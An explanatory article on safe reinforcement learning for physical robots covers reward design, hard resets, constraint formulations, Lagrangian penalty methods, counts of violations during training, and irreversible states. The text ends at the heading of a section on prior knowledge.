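# Safe learning on physical robots: constraint violations, hard resets and the cost of recovery

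## How a robot learns by trial and error, and why failures interrupt it

Safe learning on physical robots is the branch of robotics in which machines learn by trial and error on real hardware, where a bad trial can damage the robot or anything near it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers developed much of the method in games and computer simulations, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences. On a real robot, a failed attempt often stops the learning until someone fixes the problem.

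### A small robot learning to walk

The Minitaur is a small four-legged robot with two motors in each leg. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught it to walk from scratch in about two hours, without a simulator. Other robots have since learned to walk in minutes, but the parts of the process are the same, and this case is simple enough to explain in detail.

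The robot's computer reads the *state*, the situation in which the robot has to act, fifty times a second. For the Minitaur, the state consists of the angles of the eight motors, the sideways roll and forward pitch of the body, and how fast roll and pitch are changing. The team also included the last five sets of readings and commands, for a total of 112 numbers, because the hardware responds with a delay and the sensors miss part of what is going on. The *action* is the command that follows, which sets how far each leg should swing and extend.

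After each action comes a *reward*, a single number that scores the step. The team used

r = (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) − 0.05 |äₜ| − 0.5 |φ| − Σ max(−0.3 − qᵢ, 0)

The first term is the distance the robot covered since the previous step, measured by a motion-capture system. The other terms penalize jerky commands (ä is the acceleration of the joints), rolling sideways (φ is the roll angle), and folding a front leg under the body (q₁ and q₂ are the front leg angles, in radians). The team needed the last two because the robot's common failures were rolling over and folding its front legs.

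The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Here it is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The network outputs a probability distribution, and the computer draws the action from it at random. The robot therefore acts slightly differently each time it is in the same posture, which leads it to try new movements. Some robots have a second policy for emergencies, in which case the policy that is learning the job is called the *task policy*.

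Training proceeds in *episodes*, attempts that each begin from a starting position. A Minitaur episode lasted at most 500 steps, or ten seconds, and ended early if the robot fell. The robot needed about 400 episodes, totaling 160,000 steps, to learn a steady gait.

The policy should maximize the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ, the *discount factor*, is between 0 and 1. Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025), in *Gait in Eight*, trained a 12 kg four-legged robot with γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away still counted for 37 per cent of its value. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found γ = 0.97 more helpful for simulated humanoids that only have to follow a commanded speed. With that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for 5 per cent.

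The *value function* V(s) is the discounted sum that a policy can expect from state s onwards. The *Q-function* does the same for a particular action. Q(s, a) is the discounted sum to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Nobody knows this function in advance. A second neural network, the *critic*, estimates it. For each step the robot has taken, the training program nudges the critic's estimate towards

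y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′ and the action a′ that the policy would choose there. The program then adjusts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates.

A fall ends the episode, so the target in the second formula becomes the last reward alone. Repeated updates then lower the estimates for the postures and actions that led to the fall. How strongly this discourages falling depends on γ, and the effect can be roughly calculated. The trained Minitaur walked at 0.32 metres per second, or 6.4 millimetres a step. Counting distance in metres and ignoring the penalties, walking indefinitely at that pace is worth 0.0064/(1 − γ), which is 0.64 for γ = 0.99 and 0.21 for γ = 0.97. If the robot could instead lunge forward, gaining 20 centimetres in a few steps before landing on its front, that would be worth a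 little under 0.2. Walking is therefore worth much more than lunging at the higher discount factor, but only slightly more at the lower one. Early in training, when the robot cannot walk yet, the lunge may be the best action it has found. Haarnoja and colleagues saw this in simulation, where "diving forward" was a common cause of falls. Their algorithm overcame the problem by keeping the policy's choices more random.

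*On-policy* learning methods learn only from what the current version of the policy has just done, then discard the data. They suit simulators, which can produce fresh experience quickly by running thousands of robots at once. *Off-policy* methods also learn from steps that earlier versions of the policy took, which they store in a *replay buffer* and can reuse many times. According to *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), this often makes each step about ten times as useful. That is a large advantage on a physical robot, which needs ten seconds to collect ten seconds of experience.

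### Resets in a simulator and on the floor

Something has to return the robot to a starting position before each new episode. In a simulator, this takes one line of code. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the introduction to a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, describes the loop. The program calls `env.step(action)` and gets back a new observation, a reward and two flags: `terminated`, for an episode that has ended in success or failure, and `truncated`, for one that has run out of time. When either flag is true, the program calls `env.reset()` and the next episode begins.

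ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.ant* shows what such a call does to a simulated four-legged robot. The call replaces the body's current coordinates with a stored "stand" pose and adds a little random noise to the joints. A robot that was lying down is standing immediately after the call, with no simulated time spent getting up.

Falls hardly matter under these conditions. Seo and colleagues train humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, running thousands of simulated copies in parallel and giving each a random push every few seconds. An episode ends as soon as any part other than a foot touches the ground, and a new one starts.

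The standard theory also assumes that a new starting state is always available. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that typical programs request one every 100 to 1,000 steps, over thousands or millions of attempts. They write that dividing experience into episodes "hides the costs of assuming oracle resets", meaning resets supplied without effort. The Q-function leaves out the time spent on recovery. A fall lowers its value by the rewards the robot would have gone on to earn, but the minutes a person then spends on the robot are not counted, because γ discounts rewards by step and no steps pass while the robot lies on the floor.

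Most walking robots first learn to walk in a simulator, where falls cause no damage. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives the usual argument that a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which on hardware would mean months of continuous operation, with wear, breakages and a person standing by throughout. That estimate looks high for the walking alone, since 50 million interactions at 50 a second take less than twelve days. Off-policy training on hardware has also needed far less than that. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine reported in *A Walk in the Park* (2022) that a legged robot learned to walk on grass, forest trails and mattresses with about 20 minutes of training, and Bohlinger and colleagues got a forward gait from 20,000 interactions, a little over eight minutes of movement.

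There is also reason to train on the real machine, because no simulator reproduces friction, contact or camera images exactly. In tests by As and colleagues, three robots whose policies had succeeded in simulation all did worse on hardware. A robot arm found the cube it was supposed to lift but often failed to grasp it, and a model race car overshot its parking place.

So the learning continues on the real robot, where a policy that started well in simulation can still get worse. A critic trained on simulated physics can assign too high a value to some actions on the real machine. The policy then drifts towards those actions, reaches states that were rare in both networks' training data, and may lose skills it already had. In more than 100 training runs on real robots, the same team found that it usually helped to retain old data or to collect some before the first update. They also found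 that updating the policy slowly, once for every 20 updates of the critic, was crucial on all three robots. People still had to reset the robots and look after safety.

### One fall, step by step

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) also trained a Minitaur, and they limited the tilt of its torso to 15 degrees of pitch and 30 degrees of roll. Such a limit is a *constraint*, a condition on the robot's states or actions that must hold regardless of its reward. The roll penalty in the 2018 reward is weaker because enough forward distance can outweigh it.

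Three seconds into an attempt, the policy produces a command that extends both rear legs at once, and the body tips forward past 15 degrees of pitch. This is the *violation*, the event in which a constraint fails to hold, and it has occurred even if a lucky step then keeps the robot from falling. In this attempt, the robot falls onto its front a moment later. The episode ends after about 150 of its possible 500 steps, and the last step taken goes into the replay buffer as a failure.

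The robot then lies where it fell until somebody notices, carries it back and stands it up. A *hard reset* is outside help that puts the robot or its surroundings back into a state from which learning can continue. The term follows *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017). *Recovery* is everything between the failure and the moment learning resumes, and *idle time* is the time in which the robot gathers no useful experience because it is waiting for recovery or undergoing it. *Leave no Trace* describes the bottleneck of real-world learning as less the slowness of data collection than the fact that collection "stops entirely when the agent is waiting for a manual reset".

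The computer does not have to stop when the robot does. Haarnoja and colleagues ran training and data collection on separate machines, which lets the networks keep learning from the replay buffer while the robot is down. However, they can only reuse data already collected, because the idle robot adds nothing new.

Once the robot is standing, it starts the next attempt with a slightly different policy. One fall shifts the critic's estimates only a little, so the robot may well make the same mistake again.

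Ha and colleagues wrote a stand-up routine for their Minitaur, so an ordinary fall needed no hard reset, but standing up still took more than 12 seconds, longer than an attempt at walking. In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a small humanoid hangs from a robot arm by elastic ropes. The arm lifts the humanoid for a new start when its torso pitches too far or when a sensor on the arm registers a strong horizontal pull. This is also a hard reset, even though no person takes part, because the help comes from outside the learning robot.

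A hard reset can also be needed when nothing went wrong, as when the 2018 Minitaur ran out of floor and had to be carried back. Sometimes the robot is fine but its surroundings need to be restored. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can practise again.

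Ha and colleagues put the number of human interventions in a single run of the 2018 method in the hundreds. The run took about two hours, but its 160,000 steps amount to only 53 minutes of movement. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of the time and human effort that training on hardware takes. Haarnoja and colleagues made the same point and also compared algorithms by their number of episodes, because each new episode requires a reset.

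A robot learns to walk by trying movements with uncertain results. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) notes that many of the states a legged robot's policy has to explore are unsafe for the robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues add that a robot that has to discover its limits by exploring will break them many times. This raises three questions. How can a robot stay within its limits while it is still finding out what its actions do? When it fails to, how much time and labour does recovery take? And how much failure is worth allowing, given that a robot learns something from its failures and that strict caution can keep it from learning the task at all?

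## Safety constraints and what counts as a violation

Ha and colleagues set tilt limits for the Minitaur that define when the robot is violating a constraint, but not how much violation is acceptable or over what period. An engineer could require that the robot never tip past 15 degrees, that it do so in at most one attempt in a hundred, or that it spend only a few steps per attempt beyond the limit. Each requirement leads to a different formula, and a policy can satisfy one while failing another.

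### Four ways to write a constraint

Most of the formulas use a *cost*, a number that the program records alongside the reward at every time step. For a tilt limit, the simplest cost c is 1 whenever the torso is beyond the limit and 0 otherwise. The cost can also grow with the severity of the violation. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated safety tasks, gives a humanoid a fixed cost for every time step it spends above a speed limit. In a task with a low ceiling, the cost increases as the humanoid rises further above the permitted height.

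**A limit on expected total cost.** The policy should solve

maximize E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

where E is the average over many episodes and d is the limit. A problem of this form is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), after Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the most popular formulations, because the cost adds up in the same way as the reward and the same tools can estimate both. The discount factor has an odd effect here. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 400 counts for less than 2 per cent of a fall at the first step, although it takes just as long to clear up. Tomilin and colleagues define their limit with discounting but judge finished policies by the plain sum.

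**A limit on the probability of any violation.** The condition is

P( cₜ > 0 for at least one t ) ≤ δ

so an episode with one violating step weighs as much as an episode with a hundred. The probability of any violation is never greater than the expected number of violating steps. This follows because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, and that sum is the expected number. An engineer who wants δ = 0.01 can therefore limit the expected number to 0.01 and be sure of the result. As Wachi and colleagues explain, most researchers use approximations of this sort or make extra assumptions, because it is hard to optimize the probability directly. The price is that the substitute can rule out policies that would have been acceptable.

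**A limit at every step.** The condition is

P( cₜ ≤ ξ ) = 1 for every t

For the tilt limit, ξ is 0, so a single step beyond the limit violates the constraint. Enforcing this usually requires a model of the robot that can check each command before the motors carry it out. A total budget can take the same form if the program tracks how much is left. If the robot has used 24 of an undiscounted budget of 25, the next step may add a cost of at most 1. This is stricter than a CMDP, because every episode has to stay within the budget, whereas a CMDP lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser conversion. It turns a budget of d into a threshold of d(1 − γ) per step, since a cost of that size at every step adds up to d after discounting. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes 0.25 per step.

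**A penalty in the reward.** The program trains on

r′ₜ = rₜ − p cₜ

and sets no limit at all. The roll penalty in the 2018 Minitaur reward was a variant of this, with an amount that grew with the angle. Everything depends on p, and people often choose it by feel. For its comparison runs, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used penalties of 1 and 1,000.

### Two policies with the same average cost

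Suppose policy A violates the constraint for one step in every episode, while policy B violates it for 100 steps in one episode out of 100 and never in the others. Without discounting, both have an average cost of 1 per episode.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violating steps per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of any violation in an episode | 1 | 0.01 |
| Meets an every-step limit | no | no |
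| Average penalty per episode | p | p |
| Resets per 100 episodes, if each violation needs one | 100 | 1 |

Both policies satisfy the constraint of a CMDP with d = 1, and a fixed penalty gives them the same score. But if the robot needs a hard reset after each violation, they differ greatly in how much time they spend on resets. If an episode lasts ten seconds and a reset takes a minute, 100 episodes contain about 17 minutes of movement. Resets add 100 minutes of waiting under policy A and one minute under policy B.

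Policy B can also be the worse of the two. If the constraint is a limit on motor current, one violating step on a robot that takes 50 steps a second lasts 20 milliseconds and may do no damage. A hundred in a row last two seconds, which could be enough to burn out a stalled motor. Policy A might then never need a reset, while policy B would need a repair every hundred episodes. If the damage is slow wear that accumulates evenly, the two policies are equally bad and the expected total is the right measure. The constraint therefore has to be based on what a violation does to the robot.

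For falls, ending the episode at the first violation makes the expected cost match the number of resets. Zhang and Guo (2022) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, with a cost of 0 or 1 and a limit of d = 0. The expected cost then equals the probability of any violation. Policy B's bad episode stops after one violating step, so its average cost drops to 0.01, while policy A's stays at 1.

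Another solution is to count events instead of steps. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector. In the failure data used for training, they labelled every step after the first failure as unsafe. In their results, however, they counted an unbroken failure as one event, and counted a second only if the robot failed again after someone had reset it. By that rule, policy A causes 100 events in 100 episodes and policy B causes one.

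Rare violations are also hard to measure. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each finished policy over 128 episodes, more than is typical in work on hardware. Policy B would still have a 28 per cent chance (0.99¹²⁸) of completing them all without a violation, which would give it a measured cost of 0 even though its true average is 1. Over the 50 episodes that Shithil and Liu use on their robot arm, the chance would be 61 per cent.

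### During training or afterwards

Training produces a long series of policies, π₀, π₁ and so on up to the finished policy πₖ. Write J_C(π) for the expected total cost of a policy. A constraint on the finished policy is J_C(πₖ) ≤ d. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write down the more demanding version:

J_C(πₘ) ≤ d for every m from 0 to k

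A robot that falls 500 times during training and then walks without falling satisfies a safety constraint on the final policy but violates one that also applies during training. On hardware, the number of falls during training determines how often someone has to pick the robot up.

Wachi and colleagues group algorithms by whether they are meant to guarantee safety during training or only afterward. Some are designed to reach the required level of safety once training has converged, and only encourage it before then. These usually limit total cost. Others are meant to guarantee safety during training too, and usually set limits that apply at every step. Among the surveyed algorithms that learn by trial and error under an expected-cost limit, only one has a theoretical guarantee that covers training. Algorithms that learn entirely from recorded data cause no violations while they train, because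 the robot does not move, but violations may have occurred while the data was being collected.

### How the Lagrangian method works

The standard way to train a policy under an expected-cost limit is the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. With J for the expected total reward, it works on the quantity

L = J − λ (J_C − d)

The number λ, which is never negative, is the *multiplier*. It sets how much reward one unit of cost takes away, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation". Training repeats three steps:

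1. The robot runs the current policy for some episodes, and the program averages the reward and the cost.
2. The program adjusts the policy to increase J − λJ_C.
3. The program adjusts the multiplier to max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

A simplified example shows why violations happen before the multiplier λ settles. Suppose a robot can choose between a cautious gait with no violations and a hasty gait with five violations per episode. The hasty gait earns 8.75 more reward, or 1.75 per violation, so it scores better until λ passes 1.75. Let the limit be d = 1, let α be 0.1, and let λ start at 0. Each round of hasty walking raises λ by 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4, so λ passes 1.75 after five rounds. At ten episodes a round, the robot has by then committed 250 violations, where the limit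 would allow 50. This happens even when the method works as intended, because λ rises only in response to violations, and a method that starts with no penalty cannot become strict without them.

With λ at 2.0, the cautious gait scores better. It causes no violations, so λ falls by 0.1 a round and reaches 1.7 after three rounds, where the hasty gait scores better again. One hasty round lifts λ to 2.1, four cautious rounds bring it back to 1.7, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle averages exactly one violation per episode, as the limit requires, but all the violations come in a single round at five times the limit. A real policy changes gradually, so it responds to a new multiplier even later.

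Stooke and colleagues saw the same oscillation in simulated tasks and traced it to the third step. The multiplier is a running total of past excess cost, so it grows as long as there is any excess and takes time to fall afterwards. They also note that proofs of convergence for the method assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the learner may go through many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. Their remedy is based on the PID controllers used in thermostats and motors. It adds one term proportional to the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising, so that the multiplier responds immediately as well as through the running total. In their simulations this damped the oscillation and greatly reduced violations.

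*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the oscillation a broadly recognized problem, even for methods with a single multiplier. The problem is worse for methods that use a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. The network can spread a high penalty from a hazard to safe states nearby, and can later lose penalties for states that are still dangerous. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID terms with a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances, which reduces the oscillation further, but so far only in simulation. On hardware, Ha and colleagues used a Lagrangian method to keep their Minitaur within its tilt limits.

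### How large a penalty must be

A fixed penalty cannot reliably hit a limit above zero, although it cannot oscillate. In the two-gait example, any penalty below 1.75 leads to five violations per episode and any penalty above it leads to none. The best policy under the limit uses the hasty gait in one episode out of five. At a penalty of exactly 1.75, every mixture of the two gaits scores the same, including using the hasty gait in every episode. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show the same thing with a two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are a poor fit for tasks that allow some risk.

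When the aim is no violations at all, a large enough fixed penalty is sufficient. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calculates how large it must be. Setting the penalty is difficult because the consequence of a mistake can be delayed. A car may already be going too fast to stop while it is still some distance from a pedestrian. In the steps before the collision, it can go on earning reward, and discounting shrinks the penalty that follows.

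Let the reward per step lie between r_min and r_max, and let the violation come at most H steps after the unsafe action. From then on the robot receives −C at every step, forever. The unsafe action is worth at most H steps of the highest reward followed by the endless penalty:

( r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ ) / (1 − γ)

A safe action is worth at least the lowest reward forever, r_min / (1 − γ). Requiring the first value to be smaller than the second gives the condition in the paper's lemma:

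C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, the condition on the per-step penalty C becomes C > 1/γᴴ − 1. For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, γᴴ is 0.904 and the penalty must exceed 0.11. For H = 100, γᴴ is 0.366 and the penalty must exceed 1.7.

These figures are easy to misuse because C is subtracted at every step, forever, once the robot enters an unsafe state. Thomas and colleagues account for this by giving an unsafe state the fixed value −C/(1 − γ), which is −100C when γ is 0.99. Many programs, including the Minitaur's, end the episode at a fall and count nothing afterwards. They must subtract the whole amount at once, and a designer who subtracts only 0.11 at the fall has set the penalty a hundred times too low. The table gives both the per-step and the one-time penalty for rewards between 0 and 1, using the two discount factors from the earlier walking examples.

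| Steps to failure | Time at 50 steps a second | γ = 0.99: per step | γ = 0.99: single payment | γ = 0.97: per step | γ = 0.97: single payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.11 | 11 | 0.36 | 12 |
| 50 | 1 s | 0.65 | 65 | 3.6 | 120 |
| 100 | 2 s | 1.7 | 173 | 20 | 668 |

The discount factor hardly affects a one-time penalty for a robot that tips over in a fifth of a second, but it matters a great deal when failure takes longer. Massiani and colleagues derive a threshold for such a penalty that grows exponentially with the time to failure, and they warn that a learner that discounts future rewards heavily can need an extremely large penalty.

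Negative rewards raise the required penalty further. If the reward per step ranges from −1 to 1, the penalty for H = 10 must exceed 1.21. Even for an immediate fall it must exceed 1, since otherwise lying on the floor could be better than continuing to collect the worst reward. The penalty terms in the Minitaur's reward can push it below zero, and if the episode ends at a fall, the robot can avoid those penalties by falling early.

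The lemma rests on several assumptions:

- Each action has one certain outcome.
- Once a violation has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps whatever the robot does.
- Unsafe states are absorbing, meaning that the robot never leaves them. Massiani and colleagues note that the penalty has to be higher if the robot can earn rewards again after a failure.
- The policy is optimal for the penalized reward. A half-trained critic can still rate an unsafe action too highly, so the lemma puts no limit on the number of violations during training.

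The first assumption is the least realistic for hardware, where the same command can end in different ways and even safe actions occasionally fail. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in which safe actions lead to a violation with probability at most p, and unsafe actions do so within H steps with probability at least q. Raising C now lowers the value of both safe and unsafe actions, and a large C separates them only if qγᴴ is greater than p. The definitions in the outline imply that q is at most p, so no penalty can satisfy the condition as written. The calculation does work when unsafe actions are clearly riskier than safe ones. With p = 0.01, q = 0.5, H = 10 and γ = 0.99, the penalty per step must exceed 1.24, about twelve times the figure for deterministic outcomes.

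Zhang and Guo instead penalize the robot before the violation, in proportion to a learned estimate of the risk. If the estimate climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the ten steps before a violation, and the robot counts as in danger once the estimate passes 0.5, their formula requires a penalty of more than 4.1 times the estimated risk at each step. This is larger than the 0.11 above because they compare safe and unsafe attempts of equal length, with no endless penalty at the end.

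In practice, an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration, as Massiani and colleagues acknowledge, although in theory any penalty above the threshold is harmless. In simulations by Thomas and colleagues, larger values of C led to fewer violations but slower learning. Their algorithm sets C from the lemma, using the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, and trains on short predictions from a learned model of the robot. On four simulated robots, it earned rewards similar to or higher than those of methods without such a model, with far fewer violations.

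A fixed penalty can also work on one task and fail on a harder version of it. Tomilin and colleagues tested a method that subtracts the cost from the reward. It ended within the limit on seven of their eight tasks at the easiest level but on only two at the hardest. The plain Lagrangian method ended within the limit on seven tasks at the easiest level and all eight at the hardest, although it seldom earned the highest reward.

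### Counting violations during training

Most comparisons report only on the finished policy, but some recent studies also measure violations during training. *CSPO* (2026) measures how often the average cost of a training round exceeds the limit and how many rounds it takes to return below it. The frequency measure excludes the first 30 per cent of training, when a robot that starts from scratch is likely to fall most often.

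Tomilin and colleagues cover the whole run. They trained seven safe-learning methods and one ordinary method on eight simulated tasks, with 500 million steps per run, ten runs each and a limit of 25 per episode. For four of the methods they calculated the *cumulative violation* at the easiest level:

V = (1 / dT) ∫ max( J_C(t) − d, 0 ) dt

Here T is the length of training and J_C(t) is the policy's cost per episode at time t. V is the average overshoot as a fraction of the limit. Periods below the limit count as zero, so they don't offset periods above it. In the repeating cycle of the two gaits, the average cost equals the limit, but V is 0.8.

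The clearest result comes from a task in which a humanoid has to move forward without exceeding 1.41 metres per second. All four methods finished within the limit, so a table of final results would show no difference in safety, but three of them exceeded it during training. Only FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can change the policy, stayed within the limit throughout, and it barely learned the task. P3O raises its penalty while the constraint is broken, yet its average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. It also learned the fastest of the four across the eight tasks. The PID version of the Lagrangian method had a lower cumulative violation than the plain version on every task where either broke the constraint, as Stooke and colleagues had intended.

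Every method noticeably violated the constraint on two navigation tasks, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to the robot having to find its limits by exploring. The simulated humanoid acts every 15 milliseconds, so 500 million steps take 87 days of continuous movement. The results are useful for ranking methods, but they cannot predict how often a physical robot would fall.

Shithil and Liu counted violations on a real arm, a Franka Research 3. The task was to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. A violation meant entering a forbidden region of the board or pressing too hard. Each method had three training sessions of three hours each, and each finished policy made 50 attempts. Three of the methods include a *recovery policy*, a second policy that takes control when a violation looks likely.

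| Method | Response to danger | Violations per session | Success of finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | none | 56 ± 7 | 71% |
| SAC | none | 49 ± 4 | 61% |
| SAC-C | penalty on cost | 37 ± 6 | 70% |
| SQRL-style | recovery policy when estimated risk is high | 35 ± 3 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | the same, with a different risk estimate | 32 ± 5 | 66% |
| SEVI | recovery policy when risk is high or the estimate is uncertain | 15 ± 4 | 83% |

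SERL had a violation about every three minutes and SEVI about every twelve. SERL had 50% more violations than SAC-C but ended with almost the same success rate, so the two would have looked equal in a study that reported only the finished policies. With three sessions per method, the differences between 32, 35 and 37 are too small to mean much, but the drop to 15 is well outside the spread. SEVI also had the highest success rate, so having fewer violations did not reduce its performance here.

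The violation count starts with online training, so it excludes the failures SEVI needed beforehand. SEVI's risk estimate was trained on recorded failures, and Shithil and Liu used another 50 failed attempts to choose the thresholds at which the recovery policy takes over. Those 50 alone outnumber the 41 violations per session that SEVI avoided compared with SERL. The preparation is worthwhile if several training sessions use the same estimate, as they did in this study, but for a single three-hour session it would have required more failures than it prevented.

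## States a robot cannot leave on its own

A count of constraint violations does not show how many needed outside help. A robot arm that presses too hard on a motherboard can back off and try again, but one that knocks the connector onto the floor may be unable to reach it. If so, practice stops until someone picks the connector up. The arm is then in an *irreversible state*, meaning that no policy it could follow would return it to a state where it can continue practising the task.

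### What reversibility means

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment *ergodic* if a robot can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. For every pair of states s and s′ there must be a return policy π with

P( the robot reaches s′ at least once, starting from s and following π ) = 1

The robot is usually unsure of its dynamics, so this probability is averaged over all the dynamics it considers possible. Informally, an environment is ergodic "if any mistake can be forgiven eventually". "Ergodic" has other meanings in mathematics. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that this property is more usually called *communicating* or *strongly connected*.

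*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) defines a strongly connected environment using a weaker condition, which requires only that the robot have some chance of getting from s to s′. If the number of states is finite and the condition holds for every pair of states, the two definitions agree, because a robot that fails can always try again from wherever it ends up. They differ when a failed attempt can be final. For example, if a robot is hanging over a ledge and its best move pulls it back one time in ten but otherwise drops it for good, it has some chance of returning but can't rely on it.

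A robot can keep practising in an environment that is not fully ergodic. For example, a robot that tears open a sealed box cannot reseal it, but it can still practise picking up the contents. Xie and colleagues therefore call a state reversible if it lies in the same connected part of the environment as the starting states. They also assume that the best policy stays within that part. This assumption excludes tasks such as cracking eggs, where each success uses up an egg and someone has to supply a new one.

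Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, instead defines an environment as *recoverable* if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. Every strongly connected environment is recoverable, since the robot can always go back to where the reward is highest. A recoverable environment need not be strongly connected, however. Mixing cream into coffee is irreversible, but the environment can still be recoverable if the robot can achieve the same long-run average reward afterwards. For counting hard resets, the definition based on the starting states is the most useful, because a robot that can return to those states doesn't need a person to move it there.

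All these definitions depend on what some policy could do, even one the robot has not learned. A robot lying on its back may be physically able to stand up but not have learned how. Its state is then reversible, but the robot still needs help until it learns. In practice it is hard to tell whether a robot cannot recover or has not learned how, and Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible once a learned return policy has failed a set number of times.

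### Unsafe and irreversible are different properties

| Event | Violates a safety constraint? | Can the robot get back alone? |
|---|---|---|
| An arm pushes a puck off the table | no | no |
| An arm hits the table above its force limit but still works | yes | yes |
| A walking robot falls and breaks a leg | yes | no |
| A walking robot stumbles within its tilt limits | no | yes |

A puck that lands out of the arm's reach damages nothing, but the arm cannot practise until someone returns it. A hard knock may wear out a gearbox, though the arm can start its next attempt immediately. A constraint on force would prevent such knocks but would not keep the puck within reach.

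A violation can end after a single step, but once a robot enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too until help arrives. The moment a state becomes irreversible may also be impossible to see. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that can draw a lot of power for a while but must not drain its battery. At some point in the flight, the remaining charge is no longer enough to get home, but nothing breaks and the drone may fly normally for several more minutes.

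Safe learning methods usually assume that the program receives information at every step about whether the constraint held. A force sensor can supply that information, but no standard sensor detects that a puck has gone out of reach. A robot may therefore keep collecting useless data unless it has learned to detect such states.

### Why no learner can be sure of avoiding unknown traps

The usual measure of success in learning theory is *regret*, the reward a learner loses over T steps compared with the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than T, the loss per step shrinks towards zero and the learner eventually performs as well as the best policy. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a *trap* as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to T, so the learner keeps losing about the same amount per step.

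A robot stands in front of two identical doors. Behind one is a workshop where it will earn a reward of 1 at every step, and behind the other is a pit where it will earn 0. In world A the workshop is on the left, and in world B it is on the right. The argument needs five premises:

- The choice is final, because the robot cannot leave either room.
- The robot does not know in advance which world it is in.
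- Nothing it can observe before choosing differs between the worlds.
- Nobody will advise it beforehand or pull it out afterwards.
- Waiting outside earns nothing.

A policy can depend only on what the robot has observed, so the robot must behave the same way in both worlds until it has chosen a door. If it takes the left door at the first step with probability q, its expected regret is about (1 − q)T in world A and qT in world B. These add up to T, so the regret is T/2 or more in at least one world. More computing power or a better algorithm can only change q. A robot that waits outside forever has a regret of about T in both worlds.

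If the two worlds are equally likely, no strategy can bring the expected regret below about T/2. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) gives this limit for a learner that knows everything about the problem's structure except which action is the good one. A robot that faces ten such choices in a row has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right.

Common learning algorithms handle traps worse than this limit allows. Many occasionally try random actions, and *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* points out that these algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter.

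Testing cannot rule out traps either, because rare failures are as hard to measure as rare violations. A return policy that leads into a trap once in 1,000 attempts on average still has a 37 per cent chance of working 1,000 times in a row. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) studies a standard kind of certificate that a policy is sure to reach its goal. It proves that no algorithm can learn such certificates reliably from a number of samples that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the required confidence. The number of samples needed also depends on the transition probabilities, which the robot does not know.

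The argument about the doors fails if any of its premises is false. Most theoretical work on learning around traps drops one of them by assuming that the robot has some prior knowledge, gets some warning, or gets some help.

### Prior knowledge

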